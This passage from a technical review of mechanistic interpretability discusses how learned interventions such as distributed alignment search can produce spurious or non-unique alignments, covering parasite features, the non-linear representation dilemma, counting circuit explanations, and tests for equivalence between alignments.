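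At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no reliable positive effect, whether the site was patched alone or together with one other part of the sentence. The DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T, but about one in ten was larger than 0.43 T.

Here too, the result depended on the training target. Training with a squared error toward T produced larger effects than whole-state patching, while training with the same loss toward the site's own whole-state effect produced effects close to that target. A large learned effect is therefore weak evidence about the site, because the researcher's choice of target largely determines it. Matching the whole-state effect does not make the second direction a better description of the concept, since it may match the effect in size without being the direction the network uses.

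### Parasite features

The direction in the MLP block combined two parts related to the same concept, the order of the names. In *Parasite Features* (November 2026), Sutter and colleagues show that an alignment can also join different concepts. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it does not change the model's behavior. But swapping the value along a direction halfway between this neuron and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural could change the output. A swap between a sentence about a man and one about a woman could turn "is" into "are", as if gender determined the verb's number.

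A parasite feature links a direction that separates inputs into two classes to one that steers the output, although the network does not connect them. Unlike the disconnected direction of Makelov and colleagues, the first direction may have a real use in some other task. If an alignment map is linear and invertible, exchanging one coordinate gives

h* = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))u.

The vector r determines what the exchange takes from the source, and u determines where that goes. With a general linear map, r and u can differ and u can be long, so a small difference between two inputs can produce a large change elsewhere. With a rotation, as in standard DAS, r and u are the same vector of length 1. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can still find parasite features, but only if the two classes are far enough apart for the exchange to push the state past the steering threshold without amplification.

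The experiments mostly used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation alone worked about as well and, at its best layer, raised the odds of the wrong verb form about 12-fold. The problem therefore also occurs with maps no more flexible than those of DAS.

They also examined the carry variable in two-digit addition, which a researcher might reasonably expect to find. Rotations had failed to locate it in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible map succeeded at layer 20. Three further results suggest that the success was spurious:

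- The inputs with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the output changed along a perpendicular one.
- Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%.
- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

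The usual objection about backups applies to the second result, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The third result is stronger evidence against the method, because it is implausible that a carry adds 7 to a sum. It does not rule out a carry variable, which might exist in non-linear form.

### States that no input produces

Parasite features are related to what Grant and colleagues call divergent representations, which are internal states outside the range a network reaches on its own. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant's group distinguishes harmless divergence, which stays within directions that do not affect behavior, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

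The network with one unread copy shows why divergence alone is not a fault. If the experimenter changes A from 0 to 1 and leaves B at 0, no input produces the resulting state (1, 0), but this is harmless because nothing reads B. The best direction instead produces (1.207, 0.5), which puts A outside its normal range, and the output follows A. Exchanging only part of a state nearly always creates some divergence, as in the mixed settings that ablations produce.

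An intervention can be unsound even if the state it produces looks normal. For example, an alignment that links gender to verb number could take a model processing a sentence about one woman and put it in a state it usually reaches with plural subjects. That state would be unusual only for that input.

### Telling a carrier from an artefact

The effect of a learned intervention should first be compared with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. *Whose Effect Is It?* recommends attributing any excess to the choice of direction, and not counting the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site if patching the whole state has no effect. In the name task, the MLP direction fails this comparison, with an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole state.

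Patching the whole state at one position can also miss a real carrier if another position holds a copy. To detect the carrier, the experimenter has to exchange the state at the other position in both runs and measure what exchanging the first one adds. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for one additional region in this way, but a third copy would still hide the effect.

Exchanging the remainder is again a useful check. If the subspace carries everything the site contributes, this exchange should not transfer the variable. In the network with an unread copy, the A axis passes because exchanging B has no effect, but the direction with an effect of 1.207 fails because its remainder has an effect of −0.207. The direction v in the three-neuron network also passes, so this check is not enough by itself.

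It helps to trace which components write to the subspace and which read from it. For the residual-stream direction in the name task, Makelov and colleagues found that the heads known to send the position signal write to it. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These findings are better evidence than the direction's score of 140.7%, which exceeds the effect of the whole state.

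A search should also fail when the hypothesis is false. Researchers can check this by running the same method, with the same number of dimensions, on a false hypothesis, such as that gender controls verb number or that a carry adds 7. If the method succeeds there, its success on a plausible hypothesis is weak evidence for it.

A high IIA for one subspace therefore shows that an experimenter can control the output by intervening there, but the single-subspace claim requires more than that. More than one subspace can pass both the comparison with the whole state and the check on the remainder. For example, when the network does not read one of the copies, both the A axis and the diagonal pass.

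## How many alignments fit one network

Two researchers can align the same variable with different parts of a network and both reach an IIA of 100%. They need to know how their alignments differ before concluding that the network has no single variable, because many differences are irrelevant to that conclusion.

### Six ways for alignments to differ

| What differs | Example | Does redundancy cause it? |
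|---|---|---|
| The axes within one subspace | Two pairs of axes for the same plane | No |
| The stage of one route | The residual stream at layer 5 or layer 6 | No |
| The level of detail | An entailment relation, or the two words it relates | No |
| The choice among parallel carriers | Any two neurons in the three-way vote | Yes |
| The exact map | Any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees in the conjunction network | Not in this case |
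| The algorithm | Two formulas with the same outputs but different intermediate variables | No |

Changing the axes within a subspace is harmless, because exchanging the whole subspace has the same effect whichever axes the researcher uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves more generally that a recoding of the network's variables preserves every abstraction built on a given set of cells if and only if it recodes each cell separately and reversibly, and then at most rearranges the coordinates. The researcher has to update the alignment to match the recoding.

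A recoding that mixes cells can lose the abstraction even though it loses no information. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 and have separate cells. Let Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1, and let Y₂ = X₂. This recoding is reversible, but recovering X₁ takes both Y₁ and Y₂, so the two variables no longer have separate cells. To set X₁ to 0, the experimenter now has to copy the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting Y₁ to a constant.

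The same recoding can therefore be harmless in one network but not in another. Replacing copies A and B with their sum and difference changes nothing important if both belong to the cell of one variable. But if A carries grammatical number for the verb and B carries it for the pronoun, the sum mixes two variables.

Finding a variable at successive stages of one path through the network, or at two levels of detail, is also harmless. In BERT, one subspace fit both the entailment relation between two words and the identities of those words. The two descriptions are compatible because the relation follows from the words.

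Parallel carriers are different because the researcher can choose between them. In the three-way vote, where three neurons hold X and the majority decides, four cells pass. The last two rows of the table do not require redundancy. The conjunction network holds p only once, and a range of angles passes because the test records only whether the output is True.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

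Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained networks small enough to check the candidates exhaustively, and searched in two ways:

- *Circuit first.* Delete part of the network and run the rest alone. If it still gives every correct answer, it is a perfect circuit. Then look for a logic gate that fits the activations of each remaining neuron.
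- *Algorithm first.* Write down an algorithm made of logic gates, then look for groups of neurons that match its intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contains 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. A single circuit can have many interpretations because the activations don't determine which values count as true and which as false. For example, a neuron that computes p + q takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both interpretations are valid if the rest of the circuit can produce XOR from either.

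The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. The numbers grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the circuit-first method and 8 by the algorithm-first method. With five neurons per layer, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700, respectively. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

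These totals count copies of the same variable separately, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Suppose a network has ten copies of X and outputs 1 when any of them is 1. Each copy is enough when it runs alone, so all 1,023 non-empty sets of copies are perfect circuits. But only the cell of neurons containing all ten copies passes the interchange test, because any copy left out can keep the output at 1.

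*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related case with two parallel pathways that are each sufficient. A circuit with either pathway alone passes the usual tests, but adding interventions on single components makes the answer unique in this case. In the OR network with copies A and B, a circuit that contains only A predicts that setting A to 0 will turn the output off. The output of the full network stays on, so that circuit fails the test.

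Redundancy may partly account for the number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues report. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then leveled off. Networks that compute more gates have less spare capacity for copies and idle parts. But larger networks also contain more combinations to test, and redundancy doesn't explain why two different algorithms fit the same network.

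XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a circuit can easily match its output by coincidence. To test a larger case, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looks for alternative circuits in pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. One possible reason is that many subsets can supply the small push needed to change an uncertain answer.

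#### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation does not need to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that succeeds is good enough. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will identify a single one, since using one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria from causal abstraction, under which researchers must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component.

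When several components redundantly carry the same concept, whether an explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. In the OR network, someone who knows only about A can turn the output on, but they must also know about B to turn it off. A researcher who wants to remove a capability therefore needs to find every carrier, while one who wants to trigger it may need only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against concluding that "a circuit" that reproduces a behavior is "the circuit" that causes it.

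### Any network, any algorithm

The searches by Méloux and colleagues used groups of neurons. Letting the alignment recode activations in arbitrary ways makes the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
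3. In every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output.
4. The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

A sketch for one variable V shows how these assumptions combine. Because different inputs leave different activations, a map can recode each activation vector as the value of V and a label that identifies the input. An exchange combines the source's value with the base's label. If the two inputs have different values of V, no input produces this combination, so the map can send it back to any unused activation vector. The third assumption guarantees that at least one of these vectors gives the predicted output. If the two inputs have the same value, the exchange changes nothing, and the output is right because the network solves the task.

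The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It does not need copies of V, or even a component that computes V. The theorem covers only exchanges of states that inputs produce, the kind researchers normally test.

#### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiments with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. With rotations, the fit for the two equality relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the more flexible map, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even in networks with random weights.

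In the second task, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The high-level variable was the order in which the names recur, ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the flexible maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. In the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training than before. A high IIA with such a map is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

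This creates what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they will find every variable they look for.

### Linear maps, simplicity and new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear realization in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear codes. But the lack of examples is weak evidence for the hypothesis when most searches use linear maps.

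Linear maps can also mislead, because they can find parasite features, which join unrelated directions. The main condition Sutter and colleagues give is that the two classes of inputs are far apart compared with the spread within each class. The map can then amplify the difference between the classes enough to change the output, without differences within a class also changing it. In one of their examples, whether a sentence was about food or entertainment came to control its sentiment. Parasite features therefore increase the number of alignments that fit. Sutter and colleagues also point out that even the only alignment that fits could be spurious, so uniqueness would not prove that the network uses the variable.

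Limiting the complexity of the map is a more flexible version of the same reply. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress during training, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, which can learn a property instead of finding it in the network, and never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

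New inputs provide a better test. When the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences, the non-linear maps for the name task scored poorly. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on other inputs. The maps in the main experiments did work on unseen examples of the same kind. A test set should therefore contain new names or new values, not just new combinations of old ones.

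None of these replies gives a reason to choose one redundant copy over another. In the OR network, A and B are equally linear and equally simple, and they have the same value on every input, so testing new inputs can't distinguish them. Intervening on A and B separately is the only way to find out how the network combines them.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*) accept that many circuits and algorithms can fit one network. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying which one. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any network the interpretation fits, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. When two sets of implementations match only approximately, the distance between them is the greatest distance from any implementation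 in one set to the nearest one in the other.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not belong to its circuit for the task.
2. Check whether two variants of the first network resemble each other at least as closely as a variant of the first resembles a variant of the second. Score 1 if they do and 0 if not. Then do the same starting from the second network. Resemblance here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's.
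3. Repeat n times and add up the scores to get s.

The measure, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks are indistinguishable, each check gives 1 about half the time, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If variants always resemble their own network more closely, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

They first tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that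 found different circuits in the two families.

Equivalence of this kind mostly doesn't depend on the number of copies. A linear map can turn one copy of X into two and back, so a network with two copies can closely resemble a network with one. But making variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. If researchers decide this by removing components one at a time, they will wrongly leave both copies in the OR network out of the circuit, and a variant that changes both will behave differently.

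The result also depends on which alignments researchers allow. Sun and Toneva note that if every alignment is allowed, nearly every circuit implements every interpretation, as in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, so equivalence no longer distinguishes anything.

### Abstractions that hold on some inputs

An alignment can also fall short of 100% because the network handles different inputs differently. This may be why several high-level models each partly fit the middle layers of GPT-2 small when it added three numbers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine models by assigning each input to one of them. For example, a combined model might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and start with the last two when it is larger.

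Any input can go to a trivial model that has only the final total as its intermediate variable. This model is always accurate but explains nothing, so they define the *strength* of a combination as

1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model)/(all inputs).

Building a combination starts with testing exchanges between every pair of inputs under each high-level model. A greedy procedure then assigns each model as many inputs as possible while keeping its average IIA on them above a chosen threshold. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, single models covered at most about half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, the single models covered every input too.

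Some of this gain is expected, because the procedure assigns inputs after seeing which exchanges succeed. It also measures accuracy only between inputs assigned to the same model, so it does not show what happens when the base and source belong to different models.

Li and colleagues use a similar graph to find where an abstraction fails. They connect two inputs if exchanges in both directions give the predicted output, then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs were connected, but they found a dense group, mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one.

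To check that this was more than a pattern in one sample, they trained classifiers to predict which new inputs belong to the dense group. IIA on the selected inputs was 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position, and 98% when it used features of the model's activations. Position therefore works well as a variable at the ends of the list but poorly in the middle. The model may use one mechanism for some inputs and another for the rest, which would be redundancy only if both mechanisms were available on the same input.

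But high accuracy within a group can be misleading. Li and colleagues also examined a subspace for the language spoken in a city, which had an overall IIA of 14.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. English-speaking cities formed one dense region and Spanish-speaking cities another, each with an IIA of about 98%. But exchanging the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so even a subspace with no effect would have a high IIA there. Only exchanges between languages test the variable, and these mostly failed.

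The method can also help researchers choose between algorithms that give the same outputs, because it involves intervening on intermediate variables. The formula from the logic task, (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, is equivalent to (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). Because Li and colleagues had found o₁ AND o₂ as an intermediate variable, they concluded that the model uses the first formula.

### Unique up to equivalence

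The single-variable claim does not need a unique alignment, but it does need the alignments that pass to agree about the variable. Let V(x) be the value that one alignment assigns to its cell on input x, and V′(x) the value that another assigns. The two alignments are equivalent if

V′(x) = r(V(x)) for every input x, and Out(b, s) = Out′(b, s) for every base b and source s.

Here r is a one-to-one relabeling of the values, such as swapping 0 and 1, and Out and Out′ are the network's outputs after exchanging each alignment's cell. A variable is unique up to equivalence if all alignments that pass its tests belong to the same class. Those alignments agree on how the variable sorts inputs and what its values do, even if they locate the values in different parts of the network.

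The four cells that pass in the three-way vote meet this condition, because all of them carry X and exchanging any of them gives the same outputs. Their redundancy produces several alignments but only one variable. The neurons that separately control the verb and the pronoun do not meet it, because exchanging one has a different effect from exchanging the other, even though they have the same value on every input. They therefore count as two variables with the same content.

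In two-digit addition, flexible maps could produce one alignment in which the carry adds 10 to the answer and another in which it adds 7. This problem is unrelated to copies. Both alignments sort the inputs in the same way, but they are not equivalent because their effects differ. Researchers cannot say they have found the network's carry variable until they can rule out the spurious alignments on other grounds.

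Equivalence also depends on which inputs and outputs the researcher includes. The geography and politics detectors are equivalent on texts that contain both topics or neither, but not on a text about rivers. In the conjunction network, directions at 15 and 20 degrees are equivalent if the researcher measures only whether the output is True or False, but not if the researcher measures the sum used to compute it. A claim that a variable is unique should therefore specify the inputs, the measure of the output and the kinds of map allowed.

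The definition covers only exchanges of whole cells. In the three-way vote, a cell with two of the neurons is equivalent to the cell with all three. But a researcher would need to know about all three neurons to predict what happens when only some of them change, and only the larger cell lists them all.
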